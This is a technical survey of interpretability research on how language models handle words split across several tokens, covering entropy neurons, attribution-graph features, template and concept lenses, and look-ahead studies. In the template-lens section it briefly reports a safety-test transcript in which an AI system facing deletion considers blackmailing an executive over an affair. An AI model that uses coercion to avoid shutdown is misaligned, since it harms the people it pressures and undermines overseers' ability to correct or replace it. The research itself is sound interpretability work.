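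To test this, they set the neuron's activation to a series of fixed values and compared its effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher values increased σ and spread the probabilities more evenly, while the rank of the correct token stayed mostly the same. They called the neuron an entropy neuron, because entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread. A neuron one layer earlier writes in nearly the opposite direction and makes the model more certain. The mechanism may be less consistent than this, because raising the first neuron's activation sometimes reduced the entropy.

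Forcing an activation to a chosen value also doesn't show what the neuron does in normal operation. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, replaced the natural activations with their average on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured how much the loss changed, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. They did this once with σ free to change and once with σ held at its original value:

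share of the effect that passes through σ = 1 − (change in loss with σ fixed) / (change in loss with σ free)

Fixing σ made no significant difference to the effect of 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, but it removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it.

They also explained how a large vector can leave the logits almost unchanged. W turns the 768 numbers of GPT-2 small's residual stream into 50,257 scores, but about a dozen directions in that stream have almost no effect on any score. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. LLaMA2-7B has a similar group of neurons, and results for GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B were broadly consistent. A breakdown of the logits that treats σ as fixed would miss the effect of these neurons.

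One of the study's examples comes from the middle of a split word. GPT-2 small was processing a text about "Skin Peeling and Mes…", and after *Mes* it predicted *otherapy* with high confidence. The writer had misspelled the word as *Mesotheraphy*, so the next token was *other*. An entropy neuron was active at *Mes* and lowered the model's confidence, which reduced the loss from the error. This fits the neuron's average effect, which was to slightly increase the loss on correct predictions and prevent very large losses on wrong ones.

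The same neuron also moderates the model's confidence when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100-token sequences, each followed by an exact copy, which the model can predict with high certainty. During the copy, they kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average in the first half. The entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%, meaning the model became much more confident.

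They also discovered a second group, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how often the token occurs in the training text. Falling back on overall frequency is a reasonable strategy when a model is unsure. One such neuron in Pythia-410M brings the prediction closer to these frequencies by lowering common tokens and raising rare ones, apparently because the model predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. Unlike an entropy neuron, a token frequency neuron can change which first piece ranks highest, because it shifts the logit of a common fragment differently from that of a rare whole-word token.

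Later work has found entropy neurons in more recent models, but they do not always have the unusually large weights originally described in GPT-2. In Llama-3-8B they have smaller weights than other neurons, according to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), so large weights are not a reliable way to find them. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The entropy neurons were largely the same ones, with almost the same properties.

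*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) offers another test, using GPT-2 models fine-tuned to work without normalization. These models have no σ for entropy neurons to act on, and they were overconfident. Removing the three strongest entropy neurons from the original GPT-2 medium changed its entropy much more than its loss. Its entropy then matched that of the version without normalization, but their losses still differed by about 2%. The disabled entropy neurons therefore explain only part of the overconfidence.

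### "Say X" features

Because single neurons can be hard to interpret, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) replaces them with features that are each active on only a small share of tokens. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and later ones. For a given prompt and output token, an attribution graph then shows how strongly each active feature raised or lowered other features and the token's logit.

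Researchers label a feature "say X" if it makes the model more likely to write a particular token or group of related tokens. Such features are common in late layers. They make X more likely by definition, so the interesting results concern what activates them and what happens when researchers change them.

In one example, an 18-layer model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with the rest of the acronym, *DAG*. Attention heads carried information about the initials to the last position, where it activated features such as "say _A" (an A in second place), "say DA_" and "say DAG", all from layer 13 onward. Reversing the sign of the features for either *Digital* or *Analytics* weakened "say DA_". But *DAG* is a single token in this model's vocabulary, apart from a marker for capital letters, so the model was combining letters into one token rather than splitting a word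 into several.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for *capital* activated a group of "say a capital" features. This group and the features for Texas together activated "say Austin". When the researchers inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model wrote something other than a capital city. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it wrote *Sacramento*. For answers in languages other than English, the output depended more on features for a word in a particular language, which is consistent with the model determining the meaning before the language.

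Anthropic's models are not open, but Arora and colleagues found similar groups among the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They picked 23 by hand from the 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer *Austin*. The 23 included four "say a capital" neurons in layers 17–23 and three "say Austin" neurons in the last two of the 32 layers. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

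The labels are less precise than they sound. An automatic description of one of the "say Austin" neurons is "words ending in 'un'", so that neuron may help with many words that have nothing to do with Texas.

### Answers that take more than one token

An attribution graph explains one output token, so a split word would need a separate graph for each piece. The closest cases in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku are medical questions with two-word answers. In one, the model had to choose the most useful symptom to ask about in a patient with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, and it answered *chest pain*. Lindsey and colleagues traced the token *chest*. Features for heart conditions made that token more likely, partly through features for chest pain as a whole.

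This is much like what the model would need for *stragglers*, with a representation of the full expression raising the score of its first token. But *chest* has its own meaning, unlike a fragment such as *st*, so the patient's symptoms could raise its score even if the model weren't planning to write *pain*. The graph also begins at *chest* and doesn't show how *pain* followed.

In another case, the model suggested asking a pregnant patient about *visual disturbances*, and its other likely answer was *proteinuria* (protein in the urine). Features for preeclampsia, a condition not named in the prompt, activated features for both symptoms. Inhibiting the preeclampsia features weakened the symptom features and changed the model's top answer to asking about decreased appetite. The concept controlled the start of a longer answer, but the experiment concerns the choice between symptoms and doesn't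 isolate a step that turns a symptom's name into its first token.

These examples are selected successes, as the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head reads from one position rather than another. The graphs describe a replacement for the model's MLPs, so the strongest evidence comes from the interventions on the original model, some of which needed unnaturally large changes.

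A model can also write a word correctly without first representing it as a whole. In another acronym task, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to form *BOMB* from the initials of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". Features for the separate letters each raised the answer's score, but they were not combined anywhere in the graph into a representation of the word or its meaning. The model almost always got the first three letters right, but had about a 10% chance of producing something like *BOMBO* or *BOMH*.

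## What the model holds about the whole word before writing its first piece

In the *BOMB* example, the model wrote a word correctly without first representing it as a whole. In other cases, it may choose the whole word in advance. When the model is about to continue "The shepherd went back for the" with *st*, its state at the final *the* may already specify *stragglers*, so that it only has to spell the word out. Or the state may specify only *st*, and the model then works out *rag* and *glers* from the text, including the *st* it has just written.

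If the state specifies the whole word, it should differ between a text that continues with *stragglers* and one that continues with *stalwarts*, although both words begin with *st*. Copying the state from the *stragglers* text into an unrelated text should make *rag* more likely after *st*. Replacing one word's representation with the other's should change the second piece but not the first. If the state specifies only the first piece, these effects should appear only as far as the topic accounts for them. A state that represents sheep and being left behind will favor *rag* after *st*, whether or not it also represents the word. Most of the experiments have trouble ruling out this explanation.

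A model could store the whole word before writing its first piece and still work out each continuation as it goes. It must be able to work out continuations because tokens are drawn at random, but it is uncertain whether it also has a stored word to rely on.

### Unpacking a word from one vector

Kaplan and colleagues tested Llama2-7B with Patchscopes, a technique that inserts an internal vector into a new prompt and has the model put the vector's content into words. The prompt was "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". They replaced X with a vector from the last piece of a multi-token word, taken as the model read the word in a Wikipedia article with the preceding 100 tokens as context. The test succeeded if the model then wrote all the word's pieces.

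The success rate is 64% at layers 5 to 7, and 77.4% if a vector from any layer counts. So a single vector can contain a whole word, and the model can unpack it into pieces over several steps, even though it never received such vectors as input during training. Some of the failures may happen when the model reads the word rather than when it unpacks it. Busigin and Pinter found that one direction in the early layers predicts quite reliably whether a model will assemble a split word correctly by the final layer.

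This test shows that the model can produce a word's pieces from a single word-level vector, but not that it normally writes words this way. The vector came from a word that the model had already read to the end, so every piece had contributed to it. In ordinary generation, the model may not have read any part of *stragglers* before it writes *st*. The vector also entered at the bottom of the network, where all 32 layers could process it, while a word that the model is about to write may only form in the middle or late layers. Unlike ordinary generation, the test also used a prompt that called for repetition, with the word stored at a fixed position that every later step could attend to.

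Another experiment in the same study comes closer to testing what the model holds before it writes a word. The unembedding matrix W has no columns for multi-token words, so Kaplan and colleagues added them. For each word, they took the vector from the earliest layer at which Patchscopes recovered the word and converted it to the coordinates of W with a linear map fitted on single-token words. They then adjusted all the new columns with one shared matrix, trained on 20 million tokens. They made input embeddings for the new words in the same way and left the rest of the model unchanged. The expanded model could then choose a whole word in one step or begin it with its usual first piece.

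| Text | Original model: correct first piece | Expanded model: correct whole word | Expanded model: either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 32.2% | 17.1% | 28.4% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 28.0% | 18.0% | 25.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 41.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% |

These figures cover only the places where one of the added words came next. On the Arabic text, the expanded model picked the right whole word almost as often as the original model picked the right first piece. On the English texts, 60–70% of its correct choices were whole words. When the researchers instead built the columns by averaging the pieces' own vectors, the whole-word figures fell to 7–12%. So the vector the model forms when it reads a word resembles, after a linear map, something in the final state just before that word.

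This is fairly good evidence that the state often contains more than the first piece, because columns copied from the one for *st* would give *stragglers* and *stalwarts* the same score. But the choice was easier in Arabic, where the researchers added only words that occurred at least 50 times in the test text, than in English Wikipedia, where they added words that occurred even once and so had more candidates. The shared matrix could also have learned during training to pick up information that the unmodified model never uses to write the pieces.

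### The template lens

The template lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, has one direction per word, where the J-lens has one per token. Gurnee and colleagues listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages for each, which end just before the word would naturally appear and never contain it. They ran the model on the passages and averaged its states at the last position. The direction, or template, for a word w at layer ℓ is

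t_w(ℓ) = (Σ_ℓ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w(ℓ) − μ(ℓ))

Here μ_w(ℓ) is the average state before the word w, and μ(ℓ) is the average over all words. Their difference is how the states that precede w typically differ from the overall average. Σ_ℓ is the covariance matrix of the states, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot. The small term λI keeps the inverse stable. The result is the direction that best separates contexts in which w comes next from those in which it doesn't, assuming the states vary in the same way around each average.

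The template is also related to the J-lens. A result in statistics called Stein's lemma holds that if x follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and g is a smooth function of x, then

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

Let x be the model's state and g(x) the probability that the model writes w next. The left side is then how much a small change in the state changes that probability on average, which is close to what the J-lens measures for a single token. The right side has the form of the template. Real states are not Gaussian, and the probability also depends on other positions, so Gurnee and colleagues offer this as motivation rather than proof.

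In one transcript from a safety test, an AI system faces deletion and has learned of an executive's affair. At one position, the J-lens's top entries were *black* and *ext*, which is probably the start of *extortion*. The template lens showed *blackmail* at the same position and layer. For a question that requires the model to think of photosynthesis without naming it, the template lens ranked the whole word near the top, while the J-lens showed only *phot*.

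The researchers could also use the templates to change the model's answers. One question described Tchaikovsky only by his ballets and asked for his nationality, and the model answered *Russian*. When the researchers swapped the template for *Tchaikovsky* with the one for *Beethoven* in the middle layers, it answered *German*, and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens directions for the first pieces, *tch* and *beeth*, had neither effect.

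Gurnee and colleagues then varied the length of the unspoken word from one to four tokens. They used 126 questions to test whether the word appeared among a lens's ten highest entries, and 112 pairs of words to test whether swapping them changed the answer to match. The J-lens did well on single-token words but got much worse at both tasks as the words got longer. Averaging its scores over a word's pieces didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length. The two lenses were comparable on single-token words, and which one did slightly better depended on the task and the set of questions.

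These results show that the model can use a representation of a multi-token word in its reasoning. But in every question, the word was an intermediate step that the model did not write. The templates come from states just before a word, and passages that lead up to *blackmail* are mostly about threats and secrets, so a template may partly detect the topic.

The template lens has other weaknesses:

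- In early layers it sometimes shows the final answer before the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does, because both methods fit a predictor of the output.
- A small set of words ranks high in many texts where they seem irrelevant. The researchers simply removed them from the list.
- The words must be chosen in advance, and each takes a few hundred runs of the model.
- At the final layer, the word that the model wrote next was among the ten highest entries only 67% of the time, even when the researchers counted only words on the list.

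The 67% figure is the closest to the model's state before it writes the first piece. If the last layers turn words into tokens, a whole-word direction should fit less well there, and the low figure is consistent with that. But the listed words are common, many are probably single tokens, and the figure doesn't separate those from split words. Applying the model's normalization step first improved the result somewhat, so the method accounts for part of the shortfall. The J-lens predicts the next token better at this depth, but its readings must converge on the output there.

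For longer expressions, Gurnee and colleagues built an "oracle lens" on the smaller model Haiku 4.5. One auxiliary model proposes short phrases for a given state, and another converts each phrase into a template-like vector. Training rewards the first model when a combination of these vectors is close to the original state. On average, the combination accounted for 31% of the variance, after the same adjustment for covariance. At most positions, the phrases looked like continuations of the text. For example, after *for k* in a piece of code, one phrase was *, v in list(d.items()*. This fits the idea that a state contains several upcoming tokens, although the first model may also add likely tokens that the state doesn't contain.

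### Concept Lens

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) describes Concept Lens, a method that takes the first pieces shown by a token lens and searches for whole expressions that begin with them, instead of using the fixed word list. In the paper's main example, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and should reach the concept *black hole* before answering *event horizon*. The J-lens ranks *black* eighth.

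The first stage gives the model the prompt and a candidate first token such as *black*, and has it complete the name of a concept. This produces candidates like *black hole*. The second stage builds a vector for each candidate C by placing it in a fixed text that asks the model to remember C and continues with a sentence about Paris:

v_C = Σ α_t (h_t(C) − μ_t)

Here h_t(C) is the state at position t in the sentence about Paris, μ_t is the usual state at that position, and the α_t are fixed weights that add up to 1. Because the sentence is always the same, what remains after subtracting μ_t should mostly reflect the concept. The method then uses the lens to compare the direction of v_C with that of the original state. It ranks candidates and ordinary vocabulary tokens together, and a candidate's probability in the first stage doesn't affect its score.

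To check that such vectors stand for whole words, Gong and colleagues took 500 single-token words and split each into two pieces, such as *air* and *port*. They built a vector from each split word and found which of the 500 original words had the closest J-lens direction. This was the correct word in 98.0–99.8% of cases, depending on the model. When they used the first piece alone, or the average of both pieces, they found the correct word in at most 66.8% of cases.

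The main test used 2,400 incomplete sentences and five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Each sentence required an unstated concept that was two to four tokens long. A method succeeded if it ranked the concept among its top ten entries at any layer in a broad middle band.

| Method | Success rate, average of five models | Range across models if the concept is always a candidate |
|---|---|---|
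| Concept Lens with the J-lens | 36.6% | 80.2–98.8% |
| Concept Lens with the R-lens | 54.5% | 81.8–95.9% |
| Template lens | 21.7% | 67.5–80.8% |

The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens designed to be more faithful in early layers. The template lens does worse mostly because its word list is incomplete. Gong and colleagues gave it 38,400 entries, three times as many as in their reconstruction of the original, but these covered only 25.7% of the concepts. The lens found most of the concepts that were on its list. Counting a hit at any layer is a lenient test, but a random ranking of the same candidates passed it less than 0.1% of the time.

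Replacing one concept's vector with another's also changed the models' answers. The answer that fits the new concept entered the ten most likely tokens in 27.6–60.9% of trials, depending on the model and the lens. In 15.7–59.4% of trials, the original answer also dropped out of the top ten. Random vectors of the same size had this effect in under 2% of trials. The vectors therefore capture something the models use, although replacing them often didn't change the answer in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

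Only 36.5% of the test sentences involve a single written word that spans several tokens, like *blackmail*. The others involve phrases like *black hole*, whose first token is a word with its own meaning. As with the template lens, the model had to reason with the concept without writing it. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might solve a sentence without representing the intended concept.

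### Completing a word from its first piece

When Gong and colleagues gave the models the sentence and the correct first token, the models completed the concept exactly in 89.9% of cases. The test used only text and no internal vector, so it does not show that the models had stored the whole word. A model could write *st* before selecting a word, then predict *rag* from the sentence and *st* at the next step.

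The figure doesn't rule out a stored word either. While reading the sentence, the model may have formed a representation of the whole concept, which it could read through attention after producing the first token. Both accounts predict a high completion rate. Each sentence also describes one particular concept, so the first token often leaves little doubt about the rest. The rate could be much lower in ordinary text, where several words may fit.

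Words that share a first piece provide a better test, because that piece can't distinguish them. Gong and colleagues found 37 pairs of such concepts among their sentences. For each pair, they checked whether the state from each sentence matched its own concept better than the other concept in the pair. Across the five models, both states did for 19 to 26 pairs. In the three smaller models, shuffling the vectors among the concepts reduced this to 4 to 6 pairs.

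The states therefore contain more than a first piece in at least some cases. In the other pairs the method found no consistent difference, even though the researchers had chosen layers where it worked well. The two sentences in a pair also describe different things, so their states would differ in topic even if neither contained the whole expression. A simpler vector, the average of all the pieces' directions, separated 18 pairs in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 22 for the full method, and only 7 in Gemma-3-12B, compared with 26.

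To tell whether the model represents the whole word or only its topic, an experimenter would have to change the model's state before it writes the first piece, keep that piece fixed, and see whether the second piece changes. Researchers have used patching to make the second piece of a copied word more likely, but in that case the word already appears earlier in the text.

### Looking ahead in Future Lens

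Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran an older, similar experiment in *Future Lens*, though it wasn't about words in particular. They tested how much a single state contains about the tokens after the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers and continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with *New* and then *York*. They copied the state at *in* into an unrelated prompt, added *New* to that prompt, and checked whether the model predicted *York*.

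Handwritten prompts gave poor results, so the researchers trained a prompt of ten vectors for each layer, which made the model more likely to output what the copied state contained. GPT-J then predicted the second token correctly in about 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a table listing the token that most often follows each token. Second-token predictions were most accurate from middle layers, while the next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

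The prompt already contained the intervening token, but the comparison with the table shows that the copied state contributed a great deal beyond it. Linear maps given only the state, without *New*, were correct in about 21–29% of cases at layer 14, except after numbers. The trained prompt outperformed the linear maps most when the state came from a longer token or from a lowercase token with a space before it. Pal and colleagues suggest that information about how to complete long words may be present in a form that only the model's own layers can decode.

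The study grouped its results by the token at which the state was taken, not by the token being predicted. About 18% of the second tokens were lowercase fragments without a leading space, which mostly continue a word, but the study gives no separate accuracy for them. For names of several tokens, accuracy on the second token was 44%, no better than for other text. Accuracy was 95% when the model's confidence in its next token was very high and 26% when it was low. The test also used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, so the average probably overstates how much information a typical state contains. As with Concept Lens, the copied state could also help by supplying the topic.

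### Whether models prepare for later tokens

*Future Lens* led to a debate about why a state should contain anything about later tokens. Although a model learns to predict the next token, training can also shape a state to help with later ones, because later positions use earlier states through attention and the training signal travels back along the same path. An error at *rag* can therefore change what the model computes at *the*, even when that computation is useful only for *rag*.

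In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) proposed two explanations for why a model's computation at one token can help it predict later ones. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the current prediction. In "breadcrumbs", whatever helps with the current prediction happens to help with later ones too. To distinguish the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which errors at later tokens can't change the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can't learn to pre-cache, so how much worse it predicts than an ordinary model is a measure of how much pre-caching matters.

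The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each step, the model receives a number x and must return either x itself or the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. Computing each sine when its number appears is much easier than computing ten at once. Ordinary two-layer models computed the sines in advance, even when the sum was needed only once in a hundred steps on average. Myopic models did little or no better than a model that always answers zero.

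The difference was much smaller in natural language. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model still got most of the benefit of context. Another model read the ordinary model's earlier states but was trained only on its own next-token prediction. Its loss was 3.26, so ordinary GPT-2 gives up very little on the current token to prepare for later ones. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important with size.

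*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) repeated the comparison with tiny models trained on children's stories and found a far larger difference, 2.53 against 3.29. How much preparation matters therefore depends on more than model size. Simple grammatical features, such as parts of speech, developed about equally well with or without preparation.

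They then studied Gemma 2 2B, which was too expensive to retrain. They removed single features from the state at one position and measured how much the predictions changed:

Q = (total change in predictions at later positions) / (change in the next-token prediction)

A high Q suggests that a feature serves later tokens more than the next one. Separately, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions beyond the next one from a single state. If pre-caching makes these predictions possible, the maps should rely mainly on features with a high Q, but they relied on those features less than on others. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

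The evidence is weaker for split words. The study used linear maps, and *Future Lens* suggests that the completion of long words is hard to read with a linear map. The study also averages over all kinds of tokens, so it can't show whether the rest of a word behaves like the rest of a sentence.

How far ahead a model prepares also depends on what it has to write. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments with models trained on strings from formal grammars and on finding paths through a graph. The computation before the first output was related mostly to the next few tokens in the grammar task, but remained informative about much later tokens in path-finding. A word's remaining pieces usually fall within the shorter range, but neither task involves natural words.

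The difference between pre-caching and breadcrumbs is also less clear within a word than between words. A representation of *stragglers* helps the model predict *st*, because *st* is likely only if some word that begins with it is likely. Learning to predict the first piece can therefore lead a model to represent the whole word at *the*, even if training never rewards it for preparing *rag*. If the representation forms in an early enough layer, the model can read it through attention at *st* and use it to predict the next piece. Wu and colleagues would classify this as breadcrumbs, although the model would have represented the word before writing any of it. A small loss from myopic training is therefore not evidence that models work out each piece afresh.

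## Neurons that turn a partial word into its next piece

To write *stragglers*, a model that has just produced *st* runs again with *st* as its latest input and has to produce *rag*. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of one of their models that seems to do part of this job. It fires on *st* and makes *rag* more likely to come next. Another neuron fires on *n* and makes *app*, the second piece of *nappies*, more likely. Prediction neurons generally make a set of tokens more likely, but these two link a piece the model has already written to the piece that follows it.

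### An input condition and an output vector

A neuron's effect on the next token is the product of two parts:

activation = f(u · x)

change in logit(t) = activation × (w_t · v) / σ

Here x is the residual stream at *st* as it enters the neuron's MLP, u holds the neuron's input weights, and f is the nonlinear function. The first line is the neuron's condition for firing, and the second is its direct contribution to a logit, with w_t, v and σ as before. The *st* neuron fires only if the current token is *st*. For this neuron, w_rag · v is large and positive.

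Adding a fixed amount to a token's logit multiplies its odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *rag* would have a probability of 0.10 without the neuron, and the neuron adds 2 to its logit and nothing to the others. This multiplies the odds of *rag* from 1:9 by e², or about 7.4, and raises its probability to 0.45.

Elhage and colleagues describe such a neuron as effectively an extra vocabulary item that the model can use only after certain tokens. After *st*, the neuron adds a vector that has a high dot product with the column for *rag*, so the two pieces behave somewhat like a single vocabulary item.

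A real column for *stragglers* would compete with *soldiers* at the word *the*, but the neuron acts one step later, after the model has already chosen *st*. It therefore can't correct a first piece that was chosen only because several words share it. The neuron also covers only the step from *st* to *rag*, and Elhage and colleagues don't report a neuron for the step from *rag* to *glers*.

A model also can't have a separate neuron for every such step. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, while GPT-2 medium has 98,304 neurons. Only a tiny share of those pairs occur inside real words, but that is probably still too many for the few thousand neurons in each late layer. Elhage and colleagues favor the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. Particularly useful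 features may still get their own neuron. If this is right, models mostly carry out these steps with groups of neurons, and the *st* neuron is unusually easy to interpret.

### Frequency, recognition and context

A model could have three kinds of reason to write *rag* after *st*. The pair may be common. The pieces so far may form the beginning of a known word. Or the rest of the text may indicate which word should come. Bayes' rule, applied twice, separates them. Let s be the latest piece, e any earlier pieces of the same word, r the text before the word, and t the next token:

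log p(t | s, e, r) = log p(t | s) + log [ p(e | s, t) / p(e | s) ] + log [ p(r | s, e, t) / p(r | s, e) ]

The term log p(t | s) represents the frequency of the pair. The term with e represents recognition of the partial word, and measures how much better the earlier pieces fit if t comes next. The term with r does the same for the context. The formula describes what an ideal predictor has to combine, but a network may compute the result another way.

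No pieces come before *st*, so recognition contributes nothing and the model's prediction of the next piece depends only on frequency and context. In the invented example about the shepherd, *rag* was 1.2 times as likely as *al*, the second piece of *stalwarts*. If *al* follows *st* twice as often as *rag* does in general text, context must contribute ln 2.4, or about 0.88, in favor of *rag* to produce that ratio. Recognition does contribute after *rag*. That piece alone seldom leads to *glers*, but few other pieces are likely to follow when *st* comes before it.

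Busigin and Pinter give an example in which recognition failed. When they split *advanced* into *ad* and *vanced*, Llama2-7B predicted suitable next words such as *technology*. When they split it into *advance* and *d*, the model predicted *raft* and *iet*. It apparently treated *d* as the start of a new word, such as *draft* or *diet*, and continued from that piece alone.

The description of the *st* neuron fits more than one of these sources. A neuron that fires on every *st* and boosts *rag* by the same amount each time would just store a frequent pair. A neuron that converts a word-level representation into pieces would have to fire more strongly when *stragglers* fits the context than when *stalwarts* does. Elhage and colleagues interpret their neurons as decoding a word that the model represents internally, but their examples don't include this comparison.

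### A test with a shared first piece

The comparison needs pairs of texts, one leading to *stragglers* and one to *stalwarts*, with *st* already appended to both. The quantity to measure is

D = logit(rag) − logit(al)

Both texts end in the same piece, so any difference in D between them must come from the context, not from the frequency of the pair or recognition of the partial word. To test whether a particular neuron contributes to this difference, an experimenter can copy its activation from the *stragglers* text into the *stalwarts* text and see whether D rises.

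Ablation would not be enough. Removing a neuron that stores only the pair would also make *rag* less likely in both texts, so a drop in its probability doesn't distinguish the two explanations. Copying the activation does, because a neuron that responds only to *st* has the same activation in both texts and the copy changes nothing. For later pieces, a further comparison keeps the latest piece the same and varies the earlier ones. The possible results are:

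| What the neuron responds to | Same pieces, different intended word | Same latest piece, different earlier pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The latest piece alone | Same activation | Same activation |
| The partial word | Same activation | Different activation |
| The intended word | Different activation | Different activation if the intended word differs |

To rule out the possibility that the neuron responds only to the topic, the experimenter would need pairs on the same topic in which only one of the two words makes sense. A stricter test would change the representation of the intended word at *the*, before the model writes *st*, and check whether the neuron's activation at *st* also changes.

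Busigin and Pinter already use pairs like these to study reading. In one pair, *folder* and *food* are both split so that the first piece is *fo*, and Llama2-7B reconstructs *folder* well but *food* badly. Because the first piece is the same, attention should bring nearly the same information to the last position. Copying the Layer 1 attention output from successes like *folder* into failures like *food* closed only 1% of the gap on average, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. The design separates attention from the MLP cleanly, but the words had no text before them. Testing how a model chooses between continuations would require adding context.

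### How earlier pieces reach the current position

A model needs attention to recognize a partial word, because the embedding of *rag* contains nothing about the *st* before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes "subword joiner heads", which attend only to earlier pieces of the word that the current token belongs to. Researchers first saw them in translation models in 2019. At *rag*, such a head would add information from the vector at *st* to the stream, where neurons in later layers can use information about both pieces.

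Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, reported heads of this kind in Llama 2-7B and called them subword merging heads. They treated the stream after each step as a sum of vectors and scored each vector by how close it lies to that sum. On 1,000 sentences of web text, which heads and MLPs were important depended strongly on whether the current token was the first piece of a word or a later one. The MLP in the last layer, where Elhage and colleagues found the *st* neuron, was also highly important. The scores measure how much each component contributes to the stream, but Ferrando and Voita didn't remove the heads to test whether the model could still continue words.

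Busigin and Pinter found causal evidence in how Llama2-7B reads words. They traced most of the effect of Layer 1 attention to three heads. Copying the output of one head closed 17% of the gap between a failed and a successful reconstruction, and copying all three closed 39%, compared with 53% for the whole attention output. The effect came from the content the heads took from the earlier piece, and changing where they attended made a negligible difference. Their output points only slightly toward the embedding of the complete word, so the heads mainly carry information about which piece came before.

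In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) blocked this kind of attention. They gave three models questions split into single characters and measured how many of the normal tokens they could recover from the models' internal states. At the best layer, they recovered 51–97% of the tokens, depending on the model and question set. Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers substantially reduced recovery. Blocking it from an early layer onward also made the models' answers less accurate.

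These experiments tested how models read words, but the result should largely carry over to writing. A model processes the pieces it has written in the same way as pieces from a prompt, and attention at *rag* can't use later pieces such as *glers*. The attention heads therefore do the same thing at *rag* whether the model is reading *stragglers* or partway through writing it. It is less clear whether the findings about the MLPs carry over, because *st* plus *rag* isn't a word and the experiments measured how well a model represents complete words.

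Models join a word's pieces early enough for late neurons to use the result. In Llama2-7B, the last position had 80% of what it needed by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words. The number of layers this takes depends on how a model encodes position. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position took five to ten layers, while models that use rotary encoding, which makes the distance between tokens easy to read, took one to five.

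Some early heads track position without helping to continue words. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports an ablation of a position signal that a cluster of early heads writes into the residual stream. Removing the signal raised the loss by 0.028 for tokens inside numbers and by 0.016 for tokens that start a word, but lowered it by 0.006 for continuation pieces. The signal seems to help a model move on through a sequence rather than finish a word. This breakdown is useful because few ablation studies report continuation pieces separately.

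### When earlier pieces fade

A late neuron can fire on *st* only if the late layers still have some trace of that token. But by then a model may have replaced the pieces of a word with a representation of the word's meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) measures how long the pieces remain readable in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b.

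Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of ordinary text. Each probe takes the state at one layer and position and predicts a nearby token, from three positions back to one ahead. At the last token of a name, the probes' accuracy on both the current token and earlier ones dropped sharply within roughly the first nine layers. The last tokens of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles showed the same pattern. They had expected the last token of a name to store the tokens before it, so that *Wars* would contain a record of *Star*. They call the drop token erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model has formed a representation of the whole expression.

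More important for writing, the drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names. *Star* remained readable at its own position, which makes sense because it could still begin something other than *Star Wars*. If partial words behave like partial names, *st* and *rag* stay readable at their positions while the word is unfinished, and late neurons can respond to them. Feucht and colleagues published this breakdown by position only for names, so extending it to words is an inference.

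They also checked whether the drop came from the probes having seen too few names in training. In that case, the probes should also have done worse on the first and middle tokens, and they mostly didn't. The drop also persisted in Llama-2-7b after they removed sequences common in the training data. But a linear probe can miss information that the network stores in another form, so the "erased" information may only have been recoded.

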